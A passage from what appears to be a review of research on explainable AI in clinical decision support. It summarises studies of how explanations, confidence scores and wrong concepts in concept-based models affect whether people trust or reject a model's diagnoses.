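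Studies of other kinds of explanation give further reason for caution. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan found that high confidence scores made 28 healthcare professionals trust a breast cancer system too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less willing to agree with the system. Showing how confident a model is in each concept could have similar effects.

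Wrong concepts can also make people reject a correct label. *ReCAP* (2026) compared methods that build a medical diagnosis one concept at a time. With the strongest existing method, 27% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with about 10% for the paper's own method. A doctor who notices such an error has good reason to doubt a correct diagnosis.

Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect using images of sparrows. Each additional wrong concept cut the odds of accepting a correct label by an estimated 28% among people who could only view the concepts, but the odds didn't fall among people who could change them. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was clear by itself, and no image had more than two wrong concepts. If the difference is real, letting people correct a concept may be useful even when it doesn't change the label, because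 they can see that the model's answer stays the same after they fix the mistake.
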